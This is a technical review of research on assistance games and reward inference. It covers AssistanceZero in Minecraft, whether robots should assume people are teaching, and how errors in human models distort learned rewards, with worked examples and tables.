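*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scales assistance games up to Minecraft, where an assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan it can't see. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

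The first attempt used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It had to learn to guess the plan while also learning to act on its guesses. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version completed only 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through sequences of moves, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does in chess. With the same simulated person, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the person's placements and removals from 200 to 158.

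To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They compared several models of human behaviour with recordings of 18 sessions in which five people built houses. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped. The table gives the two models that only maximise reward and the best version of each of the others. A lower prediction error means the model predicted people's actions better.

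| Human model | Prediction error, people building alone | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, roughly a Boltzmann chooser | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, close to exact | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted them badly. Assistants trained with these models also did worst when paired with other simulated people. Laidlaw and colleagues see this as a problem with treating people as exactly rational or Boltzmann-rational, and they chose imitation combined with planning for the final assistant. But the PPO model hardly ever made a mistake that slowed it down, so the comparison doesn't rule out a Boltzmann model with more noise.

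None of these models represents the person as teaching. In the formal game, the person's action depends on the state and the goal but not on what the assistant believes. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this with the 2016 result about optimal policies, but in that result the human's action can also depend on the robot's belief, which makes teaching possible. The assistant may still have picked up some teaching from the recordings, if the five builders acted more clearly when they had a helper.

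In a study with 16 new participants, each person built one house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers. People rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an experienced human player and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it would remove the other extra blocks. It could learn this without assuming that the person meant to teach it, since someone who only wanted to fix the wall would remove the same block.

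The study shows that an assistant can be useful with a good model of ordinary behaviour. It didn't test whether an assistant that expected people to teach it would have been better.

### Conversation, repeated play and lessons

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to assistants based on language models, which can both talk with a user and act. The assistant models the user as a fixed rule that gives the probability of each message, given the conversation so far and what the user wants. In the experiments, a language model plays the user. The assistant's model of the user differs from this simulated user, which is more realistic than giving the assistant a perfect model. The simulated user may explain things helpfully, but its rule for choosing messages does not adapt to how the assistant interprets them, whereas a pedagogic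 human's would.

In the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human has to do more than teach, because the human plans for both players. The assistant learns from the rewards, so it needs no model of the person.

An assistant's policy in these games works like a menu. It pairs each human action with one response, and the human picks the best pair for the current preference. The number of possible menus is enormous, but an extra item adds less the more the menu already offers. This property, called submodularity, makes the 63 percent guarantee possible without checking every menu. The guarantee applies only if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits if later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they easily might with a real person. Their results are theoretical, with no human participants.

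Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, assume that the person is teaching. A robot that learns from comparisons usually chooses which two options to show the person, but here the person, who knows the goal, makes up both options and marks the better one. When the robot picks the pair, it doesn't know the answer in advance, so on average it gains at most one bit of information, equivalent to ruling out half of the possible reward functions. A teacher can choose a pair that rules out three quarters of them, which is two bits.

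In their simulations, a robot needed about 1.6 rounds per feature of the reward when it chose its own questions, and 0.8 with teachers who always knew what it had learned. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, it needed about 1.1, because they sometimes taught what it already knew. The robot reduced this to about 0.95 by showing each new teacher a pair of options that corrected the teacher's picture of what the robot knew.

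The robot in this method is still a literal learner. It rules out reward functions that disagree with the teacher's pair, but it does not consider why the teacher chose that pair over others. The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest it could learn more if it did.

Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot to lay a table, taking turns with a computer teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot ended up closer to the true reward when it corrected people's beliefs about what it knew than when it said nothing or only summarised its own beliefs, though the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations, respectively). Participants' own lessons were also more useful when the robot made corrections than when it said nothing, but not reliably more useful than when it gave summaries. The paper does not analyse the rounds in which the robot chose the questions,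 so the advantage of letting the teacher choose has so far appeared only in the simulations.

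## Is it safer to assume that people are teaching or that they are not?

A pragmatic robot, which expects people to teach it, gains most when they do. Its designer usually can't check this in advance, and the same person may teach one day and just do the task the next. A robot can treat a literal human, who is just doing the task, as a teacher and infer too much, or treat a teacher as a literal human and infer too little. Milli and Dragan proved that, on average, the first mistake never gives better results than the second. They then tested both kinds of robot on recordings of real people, and the literal robot, which assumes people aren't teaching, did better than their theorem had led them to expect. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in 2026 that a pragmatic robot has another advantage because people can steer it more easily.

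### The ranking theorem

The theorem applies to any game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff, including assistance games. The payoff can be the reward that the pair earns or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Let U(human, robot) be the average payoff of a pair. The theorem says that

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

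The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human. No other robot does better with that human, so the literal robot doesn't either.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, because that is what the pedagogic human is trying to achieve.
3. The literal robot is a best response to the literal human, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with that human.

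The two mistakes are the second and fourth pairs in the ranking. Milli and Dragan write that the fourth always does worse than the second, but the proof also allows a tie.

Suppose again that the payoff in the park example is the logarithm of the probability the robot ends up assigning to the truth, so a perfect score is 0.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | −0.20 | 0 |
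| Literal human | −0.48 | minus infinity |

The last entry comes from the quarter of walks in which a literal human is allowed on the grass but takes the pavement. The pragmatic robot then gives the true rule a probability of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. This scoring method is harsh. If the robots only had to name the more likely rule, they would tie, because both would give the same answer after every walk.

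Steps 1 and 3 of the proof require the robot to be an exact best response to the human it assumes, but step 2 requires only that the human do no worse than before. Milli and Dragan call this an improving response, and a human who meets this condition can still be quite irrational. For example, the demonstrator with α = 1 in Ho and colleagues' 2016 model walks on forbidden grass about twice as often as someone just doing the task. Yet a literal robot that picks the more likely rule is right 73 percent of the time with this demonstrator and 69 percent with the doer, because the demonstrator's clearer signals when grass is allowed more than make up for the confusing ones when it is forbidden.

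The proof also works when the "literal" human and robot are at any higher level of reasoning, as long as the other human and robot are one level above them.

### What a designer can choose

The two mistakes involve different humans as well as different robots, but a designer chooses only the robot. The useful comparisons are therefore within each row of the table, where the human is the same. The pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one when the human is pedagogic, and the literal robot does at least as well when the human is literal.

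The theorem does settle which robot has the better worst case. Both robots do worst with the literal human, and there the literal robot has the advantage. Its two payoffs also lie between the pragmatic robot's two, so it has less to lose if the designer has misjudged the person. A designer who cares about the average needs to know more. If p is the probability that the person is teaching, the pragmatic robot is better when

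p × (its gain with a pedagogic human) > (1 − p) × (its loss with a literal human)

The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain and the loss are. It also concerns an average over the person's possible goals, weighted by the robot's prior, so it can hold even if one of the robots fails everyone who has a particular goal.

### A test with real demonstrations

To test whether the ranking holds for real people, Milli and Dragan used the coloured-tile demonstrations from the Do and Show groups in Ho and colleagues' 2016 paper. Each robot started by assigning equal probability to all eight reward functions, updated the probabilities after every step, and finally guessed the most probable one. Its score was the share of correct guesses, which would be one in eight for random guessing.

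They took their models of the two kinds of human, and the parameters, from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen the parameters so that simulated paths looked like people's. Their model of someone doing the task has a β of 12.5. But their model teacher teaches an observer who expects a β of only 1/3, and such an observer learns slowly. If the demonstrator could equally well have stepped somewhere else, one step onto an orange tile raises this observer's belief that orange is safe only from 0.50 to 0.60. That gives the model teacher a reason to go back over the same tile, as real teachers do.

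In simulations with these models, Ho and colleagues had found that an observer who expected teaching put more probability on the right answer. They had generated those demonstrations from the models themselves, 100 for each reward function and type of demonstrator. Milli and Dragan got the same result with simulated teachers, but with real people the order from best to worst was:

1. literal robot, people trying to teach
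2. pragmatic robot, people trying to teach
3. literal robot, people just doing the task
4. pragmatic robot, people just doing the task

The first pair did significantly better than the last, as the theorem predicts for the two mistakes. But the theorem also predicts that the pragmatic robot will do best when people are teaching, and here it came second, so it did not have the advantage it was built for. The difference between the top two was not significant, so the data don't show that the literal robot is better with teachers.

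This doesn't contradict the proof. The pragmatic robot was a best response to the model of a teacher, but the people didn't behave like that model, so step 1 doesn't apply.

Human observers seem to cope better with the same mistake. Ho and colleagues found no sign that telling observers a demonstrator was teaching helped them less when the claim was false. People presumably apply the assumption less rigidly than the pragmatic robot does.

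### Teachers who sometimes just do the task

Milli and Dragan suspected that people who were supposed to be teaching sometimes acted like literal humans. By the theorem, the pragmatic robot's payoff varies more with the type of human, which may explain why this would hurt it more.

The researchers checked which model described each participant better. The literal model fit 89.7 percent of the people just doing the task better, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the people trying to teach. In a simulated group where 70 percent followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 percent. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

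People might also switch between teaching and doing during a single demonstration. In a second simulation, the probability of each action was a mixture:

P(action) = q × P(action | pedagogic) + (1 − q) × P(action | literal)

For the teaching group as a whole, the best value of q was 0.5. Even q = 0.01 and q = 0.99 predicted people's actions far better than either pure model, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some actions that people take. Mixing in 1 percent of the other model gives such an action at least a hundredth of its probability under that other model, which limits how badly the prediction can go wrong.

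With q = 0.5 for every simulated teacher, the pragmatic robot was still right 97 percent of the time. When q was instead estimated separately from each person's demonstrations, its accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot was again unaffected. The individual estimates tended to cluster near two values, so an average q describes most of the people poorly.

This explains only part of the result. At 90 percent, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it didn't. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot is less sensitive to them. They regard this as the best reason to prefer it. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one experiment with eight possible reward functions, in which people believed they were teaching another person. We can't tell from this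 experiment whether people would depart from the model in the same ways when teaching a robot.

### Better prediction and worse inference

Giving the pragmatic robot a better model of teachers did not make it infer the reward function more accurately. Milli and Dragan replaced its pedagogic model with the q = 0.5 mixture, which predicted the teachers' actions much better.

They then proved that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals. Their example has two goals, three possible actions and nine observations, for which the true goals are known:

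| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, times observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal 2, times observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

To measure prediction, multiply the probabilities that a model gives to the nine actions, given the true goals:

model A: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033

model B: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008

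Model A predicts the actions four times as well. To measure inference, apply Bayes' rule with equal prior belief in the two goals, and multiply the probabilities that each model then gives to the true goals. Actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal with certainty under both models, so only the three observations of action 2 matter. Model A gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after action 2. Model B gives 1/3 to goal 1 and 2/3 to goal 2. Action 2 came once from goal 1 and twice from goal 2, so the results are

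model A: (1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125

model B: (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

Model B is better at inferring the goals. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. This must be a misprint, because it would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and model A would win.)

In this slightly peculiar example, model A matches the observed frequencies exactly but loses because the prior is wrong. The robot began with equal belief in both goals, although six of the nine observations came from goal 2, and model B's error happens to compensate for that. With priors of 1/3 and 2/3, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. A model that is exactly right can't lose on average if the prior is right too.

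But real models of people are never exactly right, and a correct prior doesn't remove the problem when the model is wrong. Suppose walkers are equally likely to want either of two gates, and set off towards the one they want 90 percent of the time. Whichever gate they want, 90 percent of walkers stroll and the rest hurry. One model gets the pace right but assumes that people set off towards the gate they want only 60 percent of the time. Another gets the direction right but assumes that half of all walkers hurry.

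| Model | Typical probability given to what the walker does | Typical probability given to the true gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right about pace | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Right about direction | 0.36 | 0.72 |

(The typical values are geometric means.) The first model predicts walkers better because it accounts for how fast they walk, which doesn't help infer where they are going. A model of teaching could similarly predict people much better by capturing habits that have nothing to do with the reward, such as a preference for turning left.

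Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the human model directly for accuracy in inferring goals. This is harder, because the calculation for each demonstration sums over every possible reward function. Improving the human model can also help. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model under certain assumptions, but that without them even a small error in the model can cause a very large one in the reward.

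Another response is to help people teach. Milli and Dragan suggest that a simple robot may be better if people find it easier to understand and therefore to teach.

### A robot that is unsure whether it is being taught

A robot doesn't have to commit to either assumption. In their work on communicative demonstrations, Ho and colleagues mention an observer who is uncertain whether a person means to communicate and reasons about the person's intent and goal together.

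The park shows what such a robot could gain. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to the walker being a teacher. If grass is allowed, it expects a walk over the pavement with probability 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. After seeing one, it believes with probability 1/5 that grass is allowed, which is between the pragmatic robot's 0 and the literal robot's 1/3. With the logarithmic payoff from before, the three robots compare as follows:

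| | Literal robot | Uncertain robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | −0.20 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Literal human | −0.48 | −0.51 | minus infinity |

The uncertain robot does 0.09 better than the literal one if the person is teaching and 0.04 worse if not. It can also handle a change of route. If the walker takes the pavement one day and the grass the next, the robot infers that grass is allowed and that this person wasn't teaching.

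The failed repair doesn't necessarily count against this idea, even though its mixture model also combines teaching and doing. Milli and Dragan's introduction describes the repair as estimating how pedagogic each person is, but the result they plot uses the same q for everyone and applies the mixture afresh to every action. A robot that gradually worked out which kind of person it was watching could use the differences between people, which appear important in the simulations. It could still be misled by behavior that fits neither kind of person.

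### When the learner is also learning the task

A later simulation seems at first to show the opposite of the theorem. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) tested all four combinations of teacher and learner with simulated robot arms that had to arrange three blocks in any of 35 ways.

Suppose a red and a green block are close together, a blue one is further away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. Moving the blue block to the green one would also put it near the red one, so the learner couldn't tell which of the two was intended. A pedagogic teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. In situations with two easily confused goals, the ordinary teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the pedagogic teacher's.

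The learner guessed the goal of each demonstration, and the teacher indicated whether the guess was right. It also practised the task by itself. The table shows how often learners inferred the goal correctly after training:

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 31% | 69% | 75% |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61% | 76% | 76% |
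| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 50% | 79% | 80% |
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 69% | 82% | 85% |

With 100 demonstrations, the pragmatic learner paired with an ordinary teacher did better than the literal learner paired with a pedagogic one. According to the theorem, the second pair should have done better, as it did with 500 and 1,000 demonstrations.

"Pragmatic" has a different meaning here. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave this learner an extra reward during practice whenever it could recognise its own goal from its own movements, but no model of the teacher. Both learners interpret a demonstration by estimating how likely they would be to act that way under each goal. The extra reward discourages the learner from moving in much the same way for two different goals, which would leave it unable to tell them apart in someone else's movements. Neither learner is a best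 response to its teacher, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The experiment is still relevant to robots that learn a task and a person's goals together. When such a robot has seen few demonstrations, its limited understanding of the task can matter more than whether its teacher is trying to be clear.

### Is a pragmatic robot easier to steer?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that a pragmatic robot may be more sensitive to errors in its model of the person, but argue that people still have more control over it because it responds more to what they do.

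They don't compare the four average payoffs from the theorem in their block game, but the payoffs follow from the game's rules. Suppose both robots start with a 0.2 probability that the person wants the wide shape, and assume that the person never makes mistakes. The literal robot always completes the tall shape, while the pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean "wide" and one on top to mean "tall". A literal human who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place either block, so the pragmatic robot wrongly completes the wide shape half the time.

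| Human and robot | Points if the goal is wide | Points if the goal is tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal human, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow the theorem's ranking. But someone who wants the wide shape gets 2 points from the pragmatic robot and nothing from the literal one, whether or not they are teaching. The literal robot does better on average with literal humans only because four people in five want the tall shape, and it does better for them.

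So both papers are right about this game. The pragmatic robot does misread literal humans: after one places a block at the side, the robot is certain that the goal is wide, when the correct probability is 1/3. But a person who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can get the right one next time by placing the first block on top. With the literal robot, a person who wants the wide shape has no better move to try.

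If only average points matter, the choice depends on how many people teach. The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 points with a pedagogic human and loses 0.4 with a literal one, so at this prior it is better if more than half of people are pedagogic. That threshold falls to about 14 percent if the prior for the wide shape is 0.3, and rises to about 89 percent if the prior is 0.05. If the prior is above 1/3, the two robots act identically.

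These figures all assume the prior is right. Suppose both robots use a prior in which one person in five wants the wide shape, when really half do. The literal robot's average falls to 1 with either kind of human, while the pragmatic robot averages 1.5 even with literal humans. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a robot with the wrong prior is no longer a best response. This case is probably the strongest argument for the pragmatic robot, since designers often have little idea what people will want.

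The extra control may not last beyond the first action. Suppose both robots in the park example allow a 1 percent chance that a person does something the model would otherwise rule out. A walker who is allowed on the grass takes the pavement the first time, realises that the robot has drawn the wrong conclusion, and crosses the grass the second time. The literal robot then assigns a probability of 0.96 to grass being allowed. The pragmatic robot treated the first walk as a deliberate signal, so the second walk only brings its probability back to 0.50, and the walker has to cross the grass again to raise it further.

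## How wrong can the model of the person be before the learned reward misleads?

A machine can assume that a person is teaching it when they are just doing a task. It can also fail to account for how people follow habits, misjudge risks, overlook options and overvalue rewards that come soon. No model will capture all of this, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the machine learns the wrong goal. The theorems on this question are mostly discouraging. In experiments, small mistakes in the model have usually done little harm, but some ordinary biases have done a lot.

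### One model for the person and another for the machine

Skalse and Abate study the problem with two functions that each turn a reward function into a policy. One function, g, is the way the person really chooses, and the other, f, is the machine's human model. If the person's true reward is R\*, the machine observes the policy g(R\*). It then looks for a reward function that would lead to the same policy under its own model, and settles on some R_H for which

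f(R_H) = g(R\*)

If the model of the person, f, differs from how the person actually behaves, g, the learned reward R_H may differ from the true reward R\* in ways that matter. Skalse and Abate apply two tests. The *ranking* test requires R_H to order all policies as R\* does. The weaker *optimality* test requires only that R_H and R\* have the same optimal policies. The model f tolerates an error if R_H passes the test whatever the person's true reward is.

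The equation describes a machine with enough data to determine the person's policy exactly, so the theorems are about errors that more observation can't remove. A real machine would also make errors from having too little data.

Suppose a person values three meals at 10, 9 and 0 points. They order the best one 80 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two at random. A machine that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would infer from these frequencies that the best meal is worth log 8, or about 2.1 points, more than each of the others. It passes the optimality test because it identifies the favourite, but it fails the ranking test, since it rates the other two meals as equally good. If the favourite ran out, the machine might well serve the meal worth 0 points instead of the one worth 9.

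### What each model tolerates

| Machine's model | Errors it tolerates under the ranking test | Errors it tolerates under the optimality test |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | A wrong β | Any behaviour in which every action has some probability and the best actions are the most probable ones in every state |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong β | Some others, with no simple description |
| Exact optimality | None | None |

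In symbols, the condition for Boltzmann choice under the optimality test is that, in every state s, P(a | s) > 0 for every action a and

the actions with the highest P(a | s) = the actions with the highest Q(s, a)

The entries for the two noisy models follow from a general rule. An error in the model of the person is harmless if the person behaves exactly like someone who fits the model but has a harmlessly different reward function. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so it is harmless, even if the person's β depends on their goal. Under the ranking test, no other departure from Boltzmann choice is harmless.

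The exact model has no such tolerance for error. It treats the actions a person takes in each state as the complete set of best actions, so any departure from that set changes its conclusion about which policies are optimal. If a walker is allowed on the grass but always takes the pavement out of habit, the machine concludes that the pavement is better. The exact model fails the ranking test even when it describes the person correctly, because optimal behaviour doesn't reveal how the other policies rank.

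A machine can learn the wrong reward even by assuming one of the two noisy models when the person follows the other. In the earlier example of three paths, a driver who follows maximum causal entropy with β = 1 heads for the fork 55 percent of the time even when path 3 is better by half a point. A machine that assumes Boltzmann choice over actions, with the same β, would infer that the two paths beyond the fork are better by 0.19 points, and would send a robot the wrong way. In the reverse case, if all three paths are equally good and the driver makes Boltzmann choices, the driver takes each road at the start with probability 1/2. A machine that assumes maximum causal entropy would then infer that path 3 is better by 0.69 points.

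Under the optimality test, the Boltzmann model tolerates noise in a person's choices much better than bias. The person's most common action must be optimal in every state, but someone who is short-sighted or misjudges a risk may take the wrong action most of the time.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The machine also has to assume how much the person discounts later rewards and what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate first proved that none of the three standard models passes even the optimality test if either assumption is wrong. But they supposed that a small error would leave the learned ranking similar to the true one.

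*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the discount factor does not guarantee a small error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by removing the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies, scaling what is left to the same size, and taking half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. However small the error in the discount factor, there are true rewards for which the machine may learn a reward function about 0.5 or more away from the true one. The only exception is a world in which actions make no difference to what happens next.

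For example, a person can give up 900 points now to receive 1,001 points one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 900.9 points now, so the person slightly prefers to make the trade. The machine is given the 900-point figure and learns from many noisy choices exactly how strong the preference is, but it assumes a discount factor of 0.91. It therefore infers that the later reward is 900.9 / 0.91 = 990 points. A robot that plans with this figure and the correct discount factor values the later reward at 891 points now and rejects the trade. With larger sums, an even smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

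The robot would have chosen correctly if it had also planned with a discount factor of 0.91, because the two errors would have cancelled. Such errors cancel in general for a Boltzmann model in the world where the machine learned, since the inferred Q-values then favour the same actions as the person's own. The theorem doesn't reflect this because it compares both reward functions under a single discount factor. But the cancellation doesn't help if the person's short-sightedness is a mistake, because the robot will copy it.

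Skalse and Abate prove the same result for wrong assumptions about the probabilities of outcomes. Much as in the earlier coin example, the result holds because large gains and losses that cancel at one probability no longer cancel at another.

A machine can sometimes avoid these problems if it has good grounds to rule out some reward functions and the true one is among those that remain. For example, if only one particular step can earn any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong value does no harm under the optimality test.

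### Almost identical behaviour

Another theorem in the same paper concerns a person whose policy is always very close to what the model predicts. A model tolerates all such small differences exactly when reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart:

if distance(R₁, R₂) > ε, then distance(f(R₁), f(R₂)) > δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the reward function and δ is the largest difference in behaviour. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward function produce small changes in behaviour, as they do in both noisy models. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model satisfies the condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is.

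Suppose one person prefers A to B by 0.001 points and another prefers B by the same amount. With β = 1, the first picks A 50.025 percent of the time and the second 49.975 percent. Their rankings are opposite, but a tiny quirk in behaviour could make either person appear to have the other's ranking.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because, as Skalse and Abate note in their extended analysis, the proof only demonstrates trouble for reward functions very close to zero, which they expect to be rare. A person who is nearly indifferent also loses very little if the robot picks the wrong option. The problem would be more serious if the person's choices were almost even because they were careless about something important. Requiring rewards to be large isn't enough to avoid the problem. The theorem still holds if all reward functions have the same size, because large rewards can cancel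 out and leave only a tiny preference between policies.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues came to a more hopeful conclusion. They measured the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour:

model error = average of log(person's probability of the action / model's probability of it)

The average is over the actions the person takes. In this problem, the reward function depends on one or more unknown numbers, θ, and the machine picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely.

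Their first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions and any limit on the model error, however small, they can construct a person who stays within the limit and whose most likely actions are the observed ones. The machine's squared error in θ is still more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 like low numbers and people with θ near 1 like high ones, so when someone picks 1, the machine infers that θ is close to 1. But people with θ below 0.001 greatly overvalue a tiny interval around the number 1, and their probability of landing there is about a billion times what the model assumes. Someone who picks 1 is therefore much more likely to have θ below 0.001 than θ close to 1.

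If the interval is a trillionth wide, even these people land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model predicts them almost perfectly. The example works only because the quirk falls exactly on the action the machine saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, which seems right.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error

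The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action singles out a value of θ. The theorem requires c to be positive for both the person and the model, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets better.

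Not every sensible person meets this condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to interpret and that nobody has shown how often it holds. They also object to the assumption that a single θ fits the data best, which is false in most real problems.

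Hong and colleagues derive upper bounds on the model error for a wrong discount factor and for wrong beliefs about what actions do. Both bounds shrink to zero as the mistake does, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a small error. In the example of the deal, the robot estimated the later payment at 990 points when it was 1,001. This error of about 1 percent in θ was enough to reverse the robot's decision.

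The limits are also very loose. For a discount factor the limit is

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference between the discount factors / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the person's discount factor and the one the machine assumes. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, this comes to 500. A model with an error anywhere near that size would be absurdly bad, so the formula says almost nothing about this case.

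The experiments are better evidence. On three small grids, a simulated walker could head for a goal worth 3 points or settle for a closer square worth 1, with lava along the way. The walker moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. The machine assumed the walker was noisy but otherwise sensible, and had to infer what the goal was worth. In some runs the walker underestimated the risk of slipping, and in others it was short-sighted. The researchers calculated the results exactly, as if the machine had unlimited data. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the machine's model of the walker, without sudden jumps.

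The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the machine had to infer the position of a landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game. Ten real people then played, and they tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before reaching pads off to one side. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten, and gave the machine a series of models of the player, ranging from a nearly optimal one to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the machine inferred the pad's position.

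These conditions were easy for the machine. Each task had only one unknown number, which left little room for the large rewards that cancel out in Skalse and Abate's proofs. It also helped that the human models improved by moving straight towards the truth. When Milli and Dragan improved their model of teachers, by contrast, it became better at predicting actions but no better at inferring goals.

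### Biased people can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested stronger biases in *Human irrationality*. They created eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing, one part at a time, the rule that gives an optimal planner its Q-values. A planner with Boltzmann noise favors higher values but doesn't always choose the highest. One with an *illusion of control* raises each outcome's probability to a power n, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With n = 2, a person who has an 80 percent chance of success acts as if it were 94 percent. Other planners were too optimistic, looked only a few steps ahead, or cared about the best moment of an experience rather than the total.

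The researchers simulated these planners in 20 random worlds, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. They first gave the machine the correct human model. After observing 30 steps, the machine could infer the reward better from seven of the eight kinds of planner, each at its best setting, than from an optimal planner. The exception was a planner that distorted gains and losses. Many settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, so the result doesn't show that a typical bias helps.

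A simulated driver who has to merge between two cars shows why a bias can help. The driver might have any of four reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead, and cares a lot about speed, tries to overtake by leaving the road. The machine can therefore learn something about the short-sighted driver's preferences:

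| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the machine gives to the true reward | Normalised reward earned with the inferred reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The typical probabilities are geometric means, and the last column comes from a separate inference method. With four possible rewards, a probability of 0.25 means the machine has learned nothing.

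The machine gets this benefit only if its model of the person includes the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a machine that assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10, however the planner actually chose. This mismatch did far more damage than any difference between the biases, and the machine sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

A wrong model of the person can very easily make the learned reward misleading. In one simple case, a nearby reward is worth 1 point and a distant one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. A short-sighted person ignores the distant reward and always walks to the nearby one. A machine that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 and no discounting lowers its probability that the distant reward is worth 4 from 0.5 to 0.09 after one walk, and to 0.01 after two. It will be confidently wrong whenever the distant reward is worth 4, which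 is half the time. A machine that accounted for the short-sightedness would correctly keep the probability at 0.5, because the person would make the same choice whatever the distant reward was worth.

The trouble doesn't depend on strange worst cases, since no adversary designed these people. The results also fit Hong and colleagues' finding that the harm grows with the bias. The size and direction of an ordinary bias seem to predict the likely error better than the worst-case theorems do, because those theorems allow for reward functions that few people have.

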